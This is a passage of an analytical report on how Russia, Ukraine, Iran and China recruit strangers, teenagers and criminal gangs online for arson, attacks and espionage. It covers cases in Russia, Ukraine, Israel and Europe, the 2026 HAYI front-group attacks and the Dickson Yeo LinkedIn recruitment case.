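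Money motivated Pavel Solovyov, a 17-year-old from Novosibirsk. An anonymous Telegram account offered him and two friends a million roubles, then worth about $13,000, to burn a warplane. On 8 May 2023 they climbed through the fence of an aircraft plant and found a Su-24 bomber, which frightened them. Yapparova (2025) reports in *Children, the Shocking New Weapon in the Ukraine War* that they decided to singe the grass around it and film the flames so that the plane seemed to be on fire. Like Vitalii and his friends with their bottles of water, they had understood that their recruiter was paying for footage.

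### How far the evidence reaches in each country

Ukrainian military intelligence has posted videos of some fires in Russia on its social media accounts, which is the best independent evidence of Ukrainian involvement. This suggests contact with the arsonists, though an agency can also post videos that somebody else commissioned. Mediazona attributes most of the requests to Ukrainian intelligence agencies and some to Russian ones.

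Some recruitment in Russia may be entrapment, in which an officer poses as a Ukrainian handler, offers a teenager money to set a fire and then arrests him. The Russian human rights group Memorial says the FSB has increasingly used entrapment in cases connected with the war. Memorial also says that Russian security forces have brought terrorism charges without enough evidence to get around age limits. A recruit cannot tell a real Ukrainian handler from a false one, so even an honest confession may be wrong about who hired him.

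Many confessions may not be honest. The FSB often films them itself, and the Washington Post notes that the agency is known for coercion and that Russian authorities rarely provide other evidence. Courts hear terrorism and sabotage cases behind closed doors, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Over 150 minors convicted of terrorism and sabotage in Russia* (2025) notes, and the identities of most people convicted of sabotage are secret. This is good reason to distrust the confessions in general, but not enough to tell which ones officers forced. Pervy Otdel knows of only one sabotage case since 2022 that ended with the charges dropped.

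Outsiders can see more of the Ukrainian cases. Reporters have read indictments, attended hearings and spoken to defendants, and those interviewed did not deny what they had done. But Vitalii spoke to Reuters with a guard in earshot, and Vika, an 18-year-old whom the SBU caught in Mykolaiv in March 2025 with a bomb that four younger boys had built, could not find a private lawyer willing to defend her. The court appointed a retired SBU officer who had once investigated such suspects.

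Reuters found that Ukrainian investigators can usually show that a recruit started a fire or carried a bomb, but mostly assume that the recruiter, who used an alias, worked for Russia. BBC reporters posed as job seekers and received a price list for arson, but could not confirm that the Russian state was responsible. The SBU sometimes names a handler. In June 2026 it identified a Russian military intelligence officer whom it suspects of recruiting children in Odesa, two years after it caught four of his alleged agents, according to Radio Svoboda. The UN human rights office, an independent source, wrote in March 2025 of a surge in "credible allegations" that Russia was using Ukrainian children.

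### What war changes

Recruiting is easier in Ukraine and Russia than in London or Vilnius. Handlers in Russia can write to Ukrainians in a language most of them read, and handlers in Ukraine can do the same with Russians. Targets are also easier to find than a particular warehouse, because there are relay cabinets along every railway and military vehicles in many Ukrainian courtyards. The war has also made many families poorer and taken fathers away, the director of a Chernihiv school told Reuters. Her school now sends teachers to the detention centre where Vitalii was held.

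War makes sentences harsher, but not evenly. Of 304 people convicted of sabotage in Russia whose prison terms Pervy Otdel could establish, 222 got ten years or more. Only two of the six men sentenced over the Leyton fire and the plots that followed it got that long. Ukrainian adults can get life for sabotage, yet Mykhailo, who was convicted of treason, did not go to prison. *The young agents of Russia* quotes an SBU employee who calls the recruited children "expendable material" for Russia. Some Ukrainian judges and officials seem to see them partly as victims.

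The greatest difference is that handlers risk recruits' lives more readily in Ukraine. EL at least promised Lavrynovych a lawyer, and none of the recruits in the British, Lithuanian and Polish cases died. In Ukraine, several died within six weeks. Russia probably has more reason for restraint elsewhere in Europe, where a death could bring new sanctions or a response from NATO. It was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so the death of one more Ukrainian, even one working for Russia, would have very few consequences for it.

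## Iran's paid recruits inside Israel

Many of the Israelis Iran has tried to hire since 2024 knew from the first message that the offer came from Iran. According to charges reported in The Times of Israel's *Ashkelon man indicted for allegedly spying for Iran*, Amir Malka, a 37-year-old from Ashkelon, received a Telegram message in June 2025 recommending "cooperation with Iran" and followed the link. That December Tzvika Brot, the mayor of Bat Yam, said that he and millions of other Israelis had received such texts, and that the senders were open about being Iranian agents. He said at least ten pupils at one respected high school had admitted making contact. His figure of "millions" may be a guess, since he was urging residents to come forward.

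One network, VIPEmployment, posted several hundred links in Hebrew-language Telegram channels between August 2024 and February 2026, according to Recorded Future's *Iran Expands Handala Brand to Physical Threats* (2026). The links targeted job seekers and ultra-Orthodox Jews angry with the government. A related channel, Brave Israel, offered $100 in December 2024 for a photograph of someone holding up a written message, $40 for graffiti and $1,000 for burning a car. Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, thinks Iran's Ministry of Intelligence was likely behind both. It bases this largely on how often the accounts promoted one another, which is weaker evidence than a court would need. A Shin Bet official has called the ministry's method "spray-and-pray", meaning it spends a little on many people in the hope of finding a few good recruits.

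Other handlers disguised the job. In a case that prosecutors brought on 6 December 2026, an acquaintance in Ukraine allegedly offered the student David Topuzov work watching people suspected of theft or infidelity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*.

The first tasks were often trivial and served mainly as tests. Malka allegedly had to put a note in a cigarette packet and leave it in a bin, and another recruit had to buy and photograph a packet of cigarettes. In September 2024, the Shin Bet warned that such requests could quickly lead to arson, surveillance of public figures or physical harm, according to The Jerusalem Post.

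### Four cases

In the first case to attract wide attention, the handlers met their recruit in person, which was unusual. Moti Maman, a 72-year-old Israeli businessman based in Turkey, was smuggled into Iran twice and talked with intelligence officers there about killing Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the defence minister or the head of the Shin Bet. When he told them that such people were too well guarded, they discussed a former prime minister and mayors instead, according to Crissy's *Spies among us*. Prosecutors said he wanted $1 million in advance (Ynetnews, *Israeli businessman indicted in Iranian plot to assassinate Israeli leaders*). He received several thousand dollars. The judges noted that he was posting messages supporting Netanyahu at the time, Israel National News reported.

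Maman admitted contact with a foreign agent and illegal entry into an enemy state. In April 2025 the Be'er Sheva District Court sentenced him to ten years in prison, although he had carried out no attack. He said he had been lured to the meetings, but the judge answered that he had gone back for a second meeting (Ynetnews' *Israeli sentenced to 10 years in prison for spying for Iran*). Maman appealed to the Supreme Court.

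Elimelech Stern, a 21-year-old religious student from Beit Shemesh, dealt only with a Telegram profile called "Anna Elena". According to investigators, the person behind it asked him to hang posters, bury cash, deliver threatening packages and set fire to a forest. They say he agreed to everything except murder and arson. One package, containing a sheep's head, was meant for the home of Israel's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Jerusalem District Court convicted him of contact with a foreign agent and conspiracy to issue threats, and sentenced him to three years in prison, as i24NEWS's *Iranian spy* reports. The court also fined him 10,000 shekels. Prosecutors had sought seven years, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli brothers arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran for crypto payments*.

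A third case, which so far consists only of charges, involves a 14-year-old from central Israel. Prosecutors say he answered a job message in a Telegram group in April 2025 and opened four digital wallets, into which handlers paid more than $1,170. He allegedly sprayed slogans around Tel Aviv, filmed streets near a hospital and recorded the skyline while explaining where the military headquarters was. The handlers also wanted him to rent a flat near the headquarters, and he got as far as speaking to several landlords. When they told him to paint a pro-Iranian slogan on the foreign minister's home and film the minister, he replied that he was in school but could do it in the holidays. Prosecutors accuse him of later trying to get a classmate to lie to investigators by claiming to have transferred most of the money found in the wallets.

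Alexander Granovsky, from Petah Tikva, began by spraying slogans against Netanyahu in late November 2024. By the time police arrested him on 15 December, he had burned nine vehicles. His handler also sent him to photograph a power station, but he left without the pictures, complained about the security there and asked for more money. He bought army uniforms and supplied details of two people with criminal records, but told the handler he would not kill or wound anyone. Granovsky pleaded guilty, and in September 2026 a court sentenced him to 13 and a half years in prison, which prosecutors called the harshest sentence yet in these cases (The Jerusalem Post's *Petah Tikva man sentenced to 13.5 years for aiding Iranian agent*).

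### What the counts measure

The official figures have risen steeply, but they count different things. Iran International reported the Shin Bet's totals for 2024, and The Jerusalem Post reported those for 2025. Later totals come from Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*, Shalev (2026) on the Israeli news site Mako, and a court appeal described in The Yeshiva World's *IRAN SPY APPEAL*.

| Period | Source of the count | What it measures | Number |
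|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shin Bet | Serious espionage cases exposed | 13 |
| 2024 | Shin Bet | Israelis indicted | 27 |
| 2025 | Shin Bet | Iranian spying incidents thwarted | 120 |
| 2025 | Shin Bet | Israelis and foreign residents indicted | 25 |
| Up to 8 February 2026 | Ynetnews | Indictments, and defendants in them | 35, about 60 |
| Two years to October 2026 | Shalev | Israelis arrested | Nearly 100 |
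| 7 October 2023 to 3 December 2026 | State Attorney's Office | Indictments, and Israeli citizens charged | 69, 95 |

The Shin Bet said that Iranian plots using Israelis rose by 400% in 2025, but it counted slightly fewer people indicted than in 2024. Most of the 120 incidents evidently did not lead to an indictment that year. The agency had also announced a 400% rise for 2024, but that statement referred to people detained, so the two increases cannot be multiplied together.

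If the counts of indictments are comparable, prosecutors filed nearly as many in the ten months after early February 2026 as in the more than two years before. Israel and Iran were at war again from late February, which could have led to more recruitment, more policing or both. The case against Topuzov and four others came three days after the latest of these counts.

Shalev gives a much larger figure, 197 indictments since October 2023, but it covers work for any enemy of Israel. He found that by October 2026 courts had sentenced only eight of those accused of working for Iran, mostly for contact with a foreign agent, a lesser offence than espionage. Most of the public information about this campaign therefore still consists of allegations.

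### Did the campaign fail?

Gilad Cohen, a legal affairs reporter for Ynet, said in February 2026 that the security services had so far stopped the plots to assassinate senior figures. Police arrested seven young people from East Jerusalem whose main assignment was allegedly to kill a nuclear scientist and a mayor. Prosecutors say a handler offered Maor Kringel, a reservist, 100,000 shekels in cryptocurrency to kill his own commander. Kringel has been charged but not convicted.

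Part of the reason may be that handlers asked for too much too soon. EL spent seven months giving Lavrynovych small jobs in London before he burned a car, whereas Granovsky's handler moved from assigning graffiti to discussing violence within weeks. Painting slogans for money does not show that a recruit would kill for it. Being asked to kill also makes him aware of how serious the work has become, and he may stop or go to the police.

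But a refusal does the handler little harm if he has many other candidates, and asking everyone early may be the quickest way to find the rare person who will agree. Refusals also didn't always end the relationship. In the December 2026 case, one defendant allegedly told two others that a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, and one of them replied that they should ask for more money. Granovsky refused to hurt anyone, but by then he had burned nine vehicles for his handler.

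The Iranian handlers' impatience probably did more damage to Iran when a recruit had more valuable access. Yuri Eliasfov served in Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence system, and allegedly filmed it for a handler he had met while looking for work online. Before that, the handler had him spray "Children of Ruhollah", a reference to the founder of the Islamic Republic, on walls in Tel Aviv. An officer trained to protect a source would not have sent a soldier with access to secret equipment to commit a public crime that pointed to Iran. The handler may not have known at first whom he had hired, which is a drawback of recruiting anyone who replies.

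Iran also paid for information that was worthless or false. Malka received $4,225 but allegedly lied about where he had left the objects. Police suspect two brothers of earning more than 100,000 shekels, partly by selling the names of supposed agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The people they named had no connection to Mossad, and some did not exist.

Some recruits, however, had access to military bases or lived with someone who did. Shimon Azrazar admitted knowingly working for two Iranian agents for about a year. His partner was an air force reservist, and he sent the agents a picture taken inside an operations room at the Ramat David air base and a photograph of a map marking where she was on the base. The original indictment had accused him of passing on more, including encrypted communications data. He was sentenced to eight years, and in December 2026 prosecutors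 asked the Supreme Court for a longer term. The Yeshiva World's *SPYING SCANDAL* reports that a military court sentenced a soldier to five years for passing on information that could help the enemy.

These convictions make it hard to call the campaign a complete failure, although a conviction for passing on useful information does not show that Iran used it. Charges in other cases suggest more serious leaks. Eliasfov had received $2,500 by the time of his arrest for footage that allegedly contained information classified at the highest level. Daniil Filonenko, an army technician charged in December 2026, allegedly sent videos from his own base.

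Most recruits had no such access. In *Israelis who spy for Iran*, Saltzman, a professor of Israel studies, argues that they are still valuable because analysts can combine trivial details into something useful, especially with the help of AI. He writes that Iran accepts many failures in exchange for an occasional success. Iran would learn little from one film of a street near a hospital, but films from several people over several months could show which entrances have guards and when the guards change. Prosecutors in the Azrazar appeal made the related argument that someone who passes on information cannot judge for himself how much it matters.

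The assignments partly fit this argument. The 14-year-old and two men from Tiberias allegedly filmed in or around the same Tel Aviv hospital, and at least two recruits allegedly gathered information on former prime minister Naftali Bennett. Overlapping reports would also help a handler catch liars such as Malka. When the operative in the December 2026 case disliked one recruit's film of the naval base at Eilat, Filonenko allegedly asked a woman he knew there to repeat the job. She saw that it was a military site and refused.

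There is less evidence that Iran used such material in attacks. Seven immigrants from Azerbaijan are suspected of photographing bases that Iran later targeted with missiles in 2024. But Iran could have found large bases on satellite images, so the order of events alone does not show that it used the photographs to target them.

Reports from the ground after a strike would be harder to replace, because they could show Iran where its missiles had landed. Tahrir Safadi, a Druze student from the Golan Heights, was sentenced to 11 years in prison for passing on information about tank movements and missile impacts. He acted at his father's request and sent the material to a media channel that the Shin Bet says served the Quds Force. In July 2026 prosecutors accused another man of recording impact sites for Iran, and the Israeli broadcaster Arutz 7 reported that his handler had threatened him.

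Iran may also have wanted publicity and disorder more than secrets. Cohen thinks one of its central aims is to inflame divisions among Israelis, which would explain why it paid for slogans such as "Bibi dictator" (Bibi is Netanyahu's nickname). In April 2026 a group calling itself the Handala Popular Resistance Front published a video of a burning car and said it belonged to a Shin Bet officer. Recorded Future thinks the name is probably a front for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. The group made little effort to hide the connection, since its video included a link for contacting VIPEmployment, which says it represents Iranian intelligence. Even the arrests may deepen divisions by making Israelis distrust one another, but nobody has measured whether they do.

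The assassination campaign failed, but the cheap collection of information probably brought Iran some real gains. Their size is unknown because the known cases are those that Israel detected, and Israel has reason to keep the damage secret.

### Why Israelis accepted

Nearly every account lists money as the first motive. Two 24-year-olds accused of agreeing to install cameras, including in the village where the defence minister lives, allegedly had gambling debts of millions of shekels. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises a Haaretz investigation into at least 70 suspects, most of them young and nearly all from poor or marginalised backgrounds. But in nearly all the cases, the pay was a few hundred dollars at most. Saltzman also mentions recent immigrants and people without steady work, some of whom had little sense of belonging.

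Several of the best-documented cases do not fit Haaretz's description of most suspects as "clueless" people who believed the job offers were genuine. Azrazar admitted knowing whom he worked for, prosecutors said Granovsky did too, and Malka's first message named Iran. The description may be true of people who filmed a hotel lobby. The charges against Eliasfov also contradict Haaretz's finding that none of the suspects had access to classified information. So do the charges against a man who had served in a classified army unit and whom a handler allegedly asked to recruit another soldier (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026, *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran*).

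Saltzman argues, more convincingly, that many recruits knew roughly what they were doing but thought it too minor to matter. A single photograph of a public street looks harmless, and the person taking it cannot see what other recruits have sent. This could also explain why several recruits refused violence but continued with other work.

Social psychologists and former Shin Bet officers told Haaretz that corruption among senior officials and the state's failure to protect its citizens from the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 had left some marginalised young people believing in nothing. This disillusionment might help explain why recruitment grew when it did, but the large number of messages Iran began sending in the same period would also help explain it. Lavrynovych and the teenagers in Ukraine and Russia also took such jobs for money, without having lived through 7 October.

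## Iran's hired gangs and the 2026 attacks in Europe

Most of the Israelis who worked for Iran dealt with a stranger on Telegram. Western governments say that in Europe and North America, Iran often paid a criminal organisation instead and left it to find the attackers. Fiennes (2026), in *Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right*, writes that Iran has increasingly relied on criminal networks since 2018 to attack Jewish and Israeli civilians in Europe.

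Europol calls such crimes "violence-as-a-service" and set up a task force against them in 2025. It distinguishes four roles. An instigator abroad orders and pays for the attack. A recruiter looks for someone on messaging or gaming apps, an enabler arranges the logistics, and a perpetrator, usually young and unconnected to the instigator, carries out the attack. One person can fill several roles, as Earl did when he arranged the Leyton fire, and a gang can fill all of them except the instigator's.

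### Foxtrot, Zindashti and the Maryland contract

Foxtrot is a Swedish drug-trafficking gang that also carries out contract killings. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Swedish Gang and Leader Serving Iranian Regime*, it organised an attack on the Israeli embassy in Stockholm in January 2024 on Iran's behalf, and its fugitive leader, Rawa Majid, cooperated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence. Britain has also sanctioned the gang and Majid, as the UK Government's *UK sanctions Iranian organised crime network* records. Foxtrot routinely uses teenagers in its own feuds, including to kill a rival leader's mother, so Iran did not have to find young attackers itself. But a government can impose sanctions without proving its case in court, and the Treasury's notice does not set out the evidence.

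Naji Sharifi Zindashti, an Iranian drug trafficker, runs a second network. According to the US Treasury's *The United States and United Kingdom Target Iranian Transnational Assassinations Network*, it kills and kidnaps dissidents for the same ministry. Bernard reports in *US, UK sanction transnational Iranian assassination network* that Zindashti's men abducted Habib Chaab, the leader of an Iranian Arab movement, in Turkey in 2020 and smuggled him into Iran, which executed him in May 2023.

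An American indictment alleges that Zindashti set out to hire people to kill two Maryland residents, one of them an Iranian defector. In January 2021 he contacted Damion Ryan, a Canadian member of the Hells Angels motorcycle club, through the encrypted messaging service SkyECC. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ryan then approached Adam Pearson, another Canadian, who was living in Minnesota under a false name, and told him that he needed two or three people, including a driver.

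Zindashti and Ryan agreed on $350,000, plus $20,000 for travel. Ryan reported that "we have a 4 man team ready", and an unnamed conspirator sent photographs of the targets and maps showing their address. KUNR's *U.S. charges 3 in alleged murder-for-hire plot to kill Iranian defector* (2024) reports that the conspirator arranged the travel payment in March.

The killings never took place, and the indictment does not explain why. Police may have been reading the messages. European forces announced that same month that they had broken into SkyECC. Iran Watch's *One Iranian and Two Canadian Nationals Indicted in Murder-for-Hire Scheme* (2024) reports that all three men were charged with conspiracy to commit murder for hire. The indictment does not accuse Iran's government, so the link to Tehran depends on the Treasury's description of Zindashti.

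An intelligence service that hires a gang can use the gang's contacts. In the Maryland plan, Zindashti needed to know only Ryan, who knew a man already living in the United States, who was supposed to know gunmen. Gangs also have weapons. The Iran Primer reports that American prosecutors charged three members of an eastern European criminal organisation with plotting to kill Masih Alinejad, a critic of the Iranian government who lives in Brooklyn. A jury later convicted two of them. Police had arrested the third outside her home in 2022 with a loaded assault rifle. Few people who answer an advertisement to paint graffiti would own one. A gang can probably also enforce an agreement better than a recruiter on Telegram can, because a member who takes the money and disappears has to fear people who know him.

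Hiring gangs is expensive. The Maryland fee was $175,000 per victim, more than 17 times what Privet Bot offered the invented Estonian for a murder. A gang also has its own business to protect, and working for Iran brought Foxtrot sanctions that it might not have faced for dealing drugs in Sweden. Police watch known criminals more closely than they watch a teenager with no record, and a gang member facing years in prison for drugs can offer them information about a foreign customer.

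### The attacks claimed from March 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 9 March a statement on Telegram announced a new group, Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya (HAYI), whose name means the Islamic Movement of the Companions of the Right. A bomb damaged a synagogue in Liège that day, and two days later the group published a video of the explosion.

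The incidents below come from *United States of America v. Mohammad Baqer Saad Dawood Al-Saadi* (2026), a criminal complaint in the Southern District of New York against an alleged Iraqi militia commander.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Liège | Synagogue | Explosion |
| 13 March | Rotterdam | Synagogue | Arson |
| 14 March | Amsterdam | Jewish school | Explosion |
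| 15 March | Amsterdam | Bank of New York Mellon | Explosion |
| 23 March | London | Four ambulances of a Jewish charity | Arson |
| 23 March | Antwerp | Car in a Jewish neighbourhood | Arson |
| 28 March | Paris | Bank of America | Attempted bombing |
| 3 April | Nijkerk | Pro-Israel organisation | Attempted bombing |
| 10 April | Munich | Israeli restaurant | Attack with fireworks |
| 12 April | Skopje | Synagogue | Arson |
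| 15 April | London | Synagogue and a media organisation | Two arson attacks |
| 16 April | London | Israeli embassy | Claim of a drone attack; police found harmless powder nearby |
| 17 April | London | Jewish charity | Arson |
| 18 April | London | Synagogue | Arson |
| 29 April | London | Two Jewish men | Stabbing |

The FBI agent who swore the complaint put the total at about 18 but described only these 16 incidents, one of which was the supposed drone attack. Fiennes counted 17 claimed attacks, 14 of them on Jewish targets. Nobody died, and nobody was injured before the stabbing. Most of the bombings and arsons happened late at night, when the buildings were likely to be empty.

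The agent thought the attackers wanted both to take revenge for the war and to force the United States and Israel to stop it. But half of the 16 incidents happened after the ceasefire of 8 April, and revenge and intimidation explain those better than an attempt to end the fighting does.

The people police arrested resemble the recruits in London and Chernihiv. In Paris, officers caught a 17-year-old trying to light a bomb outside the bank. Fiennes reports that the main suspect in that case said an unknown person on Snapchat had offered him €600. That is little more than the lowest price *The Times* found on Telegram for filming a target, about $570, cited in FDD's *Ashab al Yamin* (2026). A teenage suspect in Antwerp had also taken money, according to Adarlo's *Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamia* (2026). A teenager whom British police arrested over the 18 April fire told investigators he had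 not known that the building was a synagogue. This may be true, since other handlers hid the purpose of a job, but a suspect in an antisemitic attack also has an obvious reason to claim ignorance.

By 29 April authorities had made at least 44 arrests, 28 of them in Britain, ten in the Netherlands, four in France and two in Belgium. Shtuni (2026), in *Deniable, Disposable, Disruptive*, found that most were young men, but those arrested also included eleven boys aged 14 to 17 and three women aged 47 to 59. Prosecutors had charged 16 people, seven of them minors. Only one person had been convicted, a 17-year-old British boy who pleaded guilty to arson not endangering life. Dutch and French prosecutors brought terrorism charges, while the British mostly charged ordinary arson and criminal damage. British counter-terrorism police were nevertheless investigating all the London incidents.

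### Signs of a front name

A front name is an invented group that claims attacks in place of the state behind them. Lanchès (2026), in *Hybrid Threat Signals*, found no trace of HAYI, online or offline, before 9 March. A real new group would need time to find people in several countries, but HAYI claimed attacks in three within about two weeks.

The claims spread in much the same way. Four Arabic-language Telegram channels, each with hundreds of thousands of followers, would report an attack and then publish the video. Lanchès links two of the channels to Iraqi militias allied with Iran and describes the other two as pro-Iranian outlets posing as news services. The Rotterdam attack happened at about 3:40 a.m. One channel mentioned it at 3:57, and the video followed at about 4:19. Such speed in the middle of the night suggests that the attackers, or someone in touch with them, were sending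 material directly to the channels' operators.

The group also knew about one attack in advance, so it was not simply claiming other people's crimes. On 20 March it published a video threatening the Bank of America building in Paris, eight days before the attempted bombing there.

Other claims were false. The group published footage that it said showed an attack in Greece, but Lanchès traced it to an explosion at a residential building in Rotterdam on 3 March. The group's logo resembled Hezbollah's but misspelt the word "Islamic" in Arabic. Such mistakes make a well-organised independent group less likely, but they do not identify a sponsor. Shtuni found it implausible that someone was staging the attacks to discredit Tehran, because established Iran-linked channels consistently promoted them.

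Fiennes notes that Iran's allied militias in Iraq had previously invented groups to claim rocket and drone attacks, some of which never happened. Even so, Lanchès wrote in March that there was no unequivocal proof of Iranian involvement, though much stronger evidence came in May.

### The complaint against al-Saadi

On 15 May 2026 American prosecutors unsealed their complaint against Mohammad Baqer al-Saadi. They say he is a commander in Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iraqi militia that the IRGC's Quds Force funds, trains and arms. They also say HAYI is one of the militia's fronts.

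An FBI informant recorded two phone calls with al-Saadi. In the first, on 20 March, he mentioned the attacks in Belgium and the Netherlands and said he was "running multiple teams". He also said that "our people" had carried out two attacks in Canada, which the FBI believes were a shooting at the US consulate in Toronto and an attack on a synagogue. In the second, on 1 April, he seemed to admit sending the Paris bomber. But the failed attack was already public by then, so that remark alone could have been boasting.

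Al-Saadi wanted the informant's help in North America. On 3 April the informant introduced him to an undercover officer posing as a member of a Mexican drug cartel. Al-Saadi sent photographs and maps of a synagogue in New York and Jewish centres in Los Angeles and Scottsdale, Arizona. They agreed on $10,000 for all three. Al-Saadi was willing to start with fire rather than a bomb, but he said it was most important that "the incident... be recorded".

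The next day Al-Saadi sent $3,000 in cryptocurrency as an advance. He then pressed the officer to attack the New York synagogue, and on 6 April asked for "good news tonight". The officer sent him a video of police standing in the street. The following morning, Al-Saadi was still asking why nothing had happened.

Al-Saadi was careless for a man supposedly protected by a front name. The WhatsApp account for the number he used on these calls had a picture of him with Qassem Soleimani, the Quds Force commander whom the United States killed in 2020. He also paid a stranger a day after first speaking to him by telephone. He hired through an acquaintance with criminal contacts, which is supposed to be safer than advertising, but the acquaintance was working for the FBI. Police never caught Privet Bot, EL or Jarik Deppa, but they arrested al-Saadi at a hotel in Istanbul on 1 May. His trial in the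 United States is likely to begin in 2027, according to The Jewish Chronicle.

When the complaint became public, Al-Monitor's *US says Iran-backed militia commander planned Jewish site attacks* (2026) noted that al-Saadi's exact role was unclear beyond the allegation that he had posted propaganda videos. Evidence from his phone partly clarified that role. According to the US Department of Justice's *Dual Iranian-Iraqi National Indicted For Providing Material Support To Terrorist Organizations*, the phone contained a video from 18 April showing al-Saadi and several other men on a call with someone at the London synagogue. One of the men told the attacker in English to light something and throw it, while al-Saadi filmed the screen. The phone also held footage of men in protective suits with a drone, which al-Saadi had received two days before the group claimed its attack on the Israeli embassy.

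*Mohammad Baqer al-Saadi*, a profile published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that al-Saadi sent out the group's founding statement more than four hours before the channel that announced the group posted it. Prosecutors say that after his arrest he told agents he handled media for HAYI and was in charge of media and psychological warfare for "the resistance", by which he meant the IRGC and its allies.

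No court has tested these allegations, and al-Saadi is presumed innocent. If the recordings are what prosecutors say they are, there is strong evidence that HAYI was a front and that he took part in at least one attack. It is less clear who in Iran, if anyone, gave the orders. Al-Saadi had close ties to Quds Force commanders and said he had met Khamenei three days before the war. But the messages about publicity that prosecutors quote were to a member of Kata'ib Hezbollah, and a militia that depends on Iran can still choose some of its own targets.

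### The Golders Green stabbing

On 29 April a man with a knife attacked two Jewish men in daylight in Golders Green, north London, and seriously injured both. HAYI claimed the attack that day. American prosecutors count it among al-Saadi's attacks and allege in one charge that he "and others" stabbed the victims.

Little else connects the stabbing to the paid campaign. The suspect is a 45-year-old British man with a history of violence and mental illness who had left a psychiatric hospital days earlier. He had been to prison for stabbing a police officer in 2008. A handler who wanted someone to set a quick fire at night would be unlikely to pick him, and the attack carried a high risk of immediate arrest. Adarlo reports that some terrorism specialists think the group probably inspired him rather than recruited him.

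The video also differed from earlier ones. Fiennes found that it relied on footage from security cameras and bystanders, with nothing filmed from the attacker's side. In Rotterdam, the group had its own film within about forty minutes. If the group had ordered the stabbing, it would presumably have wanted someone to film it.

Prosecutors have messages that al-Saadi sent that day. He told his contact in Kata'ib Hezbollah to "post it in the news", and wrote that if God granted them success there would be a shooting at a restaurant that night. The first message is good evidence that he promoted the stabbing, but he could have written it after seeing the news. The second suggests he expected another attack, but doesn't show that he arranged the one in Golders Green.

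The claim is best treated as opportunistic until better evidence appears. The arson in Skopje may be similar, since investigators there were also looking at possible links to Islamic State. A front name suits such claims because it has no real members who might contradict them, and its earlier attacks make the next claim easier to believe.

### Gangs, direct hiring and the Russian example

The 2026 attacks cost far less than the Maryland contract, but they were also much easier to carry out. A teenager can burn a parked ambulance without training, whereas kidnapping a dissident and taking him across a border, as Zindashti's men did, requires people who can work together and keep quiet. An intelligence service therefore has reason to use both methods, with gangs for the targets it most wants to reach and strangers for attacks meant mainly to frighten.

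The two methods also overlap. Nobody has publicly identified the Snapchat user who offered €600 in Paris, and he could have been a gang's recruiter. Lanchès points out that Dutch and Belgian criminal networks already recruited young people through Telegram and TikTok, and that the Netherlands recorded more than 1,500 incidents involving homemade explosives in 2025, many of them in criminal disputes. An organiser in Iraq could have hired from this existing pool of recruits. On the recorded calls, al-Saadi claimed to have "our guys" in Europe and Canada, but he was also prepared to pay "the Mafia" through a money exchange and take the money back if the attack failed.

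Fiennes thinks Iran or its allies probably took some inspiration from Russia, which has close ties to Tehran and had hired strangers to commit arson across Europe for several years. Two of the four channels that spread HAYI's claims also had links to Russian networks under sanctions. Those links show that the propagandists shared material and perhaps an audience, but they are not evidence that anyone passed on advice about recruitment.

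Iran also had its own experience to draw on. It was using criminals in Europe before Russia's campaign began in earnest in 2022, its handlers had been recruiting Israelis online since at least 2024, and its Iraqi allies had long used invented groups. Russia may have shown that small fires set by untrained people could worry governments, but Iran could have learned the rest of the method from its own operations and from European gangs.

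The campaign was also more open than most of Russia's. Leyton's arsonists did not say whom they worked for, and Direct Action pretended to be British. HAYI used a logo resembling Hezbollah's and published its threats through channels that already supported Iran. FDD calls this "(semi) plausible deniability". Jewish communities and Western governments could guess who was threatening them, but Tehran had never admitted anything.

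## Fake job offers and professional networking sites as a route to espionage

An intelligence service that wants secrets needs someone who already has access to them, unlike the people who set fires for HAYI, who needed little more than to live near the target. Its recruiters therefore search sites such as LinkedIn, where people publish their employers and careers. Posing as headhunters or consultancies, they offer paid research work, buy a harmless report and then ask for less public information. Western governments' accusations of this are mostly against China, which denies them.

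In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How China uses LinkedIn to recruit spies abroad*, William Evanina, then the head of an American counterintelligence agency, said that sending friend requests from a computer in China was more efficient than sending a spy to the United States to recruit one person.

### The Dickson Yeo case

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean known as Dickson Yeo, recruited Americans for Chinese intelligence. His case is unusually well documented because he agreed to the Justice Department's detailed *Statement of Offense* when he pleaded guilty in July 2020.

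In 2015 Yeo, then a doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing on politics in Southeast Asia. People who said they worked for Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports, and he came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. They used false names but were open about working for the Chinese government. One asked him to sign a contract with the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Yeo refused, but continued to work for him and the others.

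He met one handler about 20 times and another about 25 times, always in China. His handlers wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States. More than once, all his handlers gave him exactly the same question, so he concluded that a central office in Beijing was assigning the research topics.

Around 2018, one handler told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave the company the same name as a prominent American firm. He later told investigators that more than 400 people sent in CVs, and that 90% of them were American military or government personnel with security clearances. Yeo sent a handler the CVs that looked interesting.

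Yeo also searched a professional networking site, which began suggesting more people like those he had contacted. He checked the suggestions almost every day and said it felt almost like an addiction. His handlers told him to find out whether a candidate was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children. This approach was closer to the KGB's old way of choosing agents than to Privet Bot's brief questions.

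The statement describes three of Yeo's recruits. The first, a civilian with a high-level clearance who worked on the air force's F-35B programme, had money troubles. This recruit wrote Yeo a report and explained what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region. The second, a State Department employee, wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000, and worried that he would lose his pension if his employer found out. The third, an army officer at the Pentagon, had answered the job advertisement. He wrote about how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 into his wife's bank account. Yeo told his recruits that the reports were for clients in Asia and did not mention the Chinese government.

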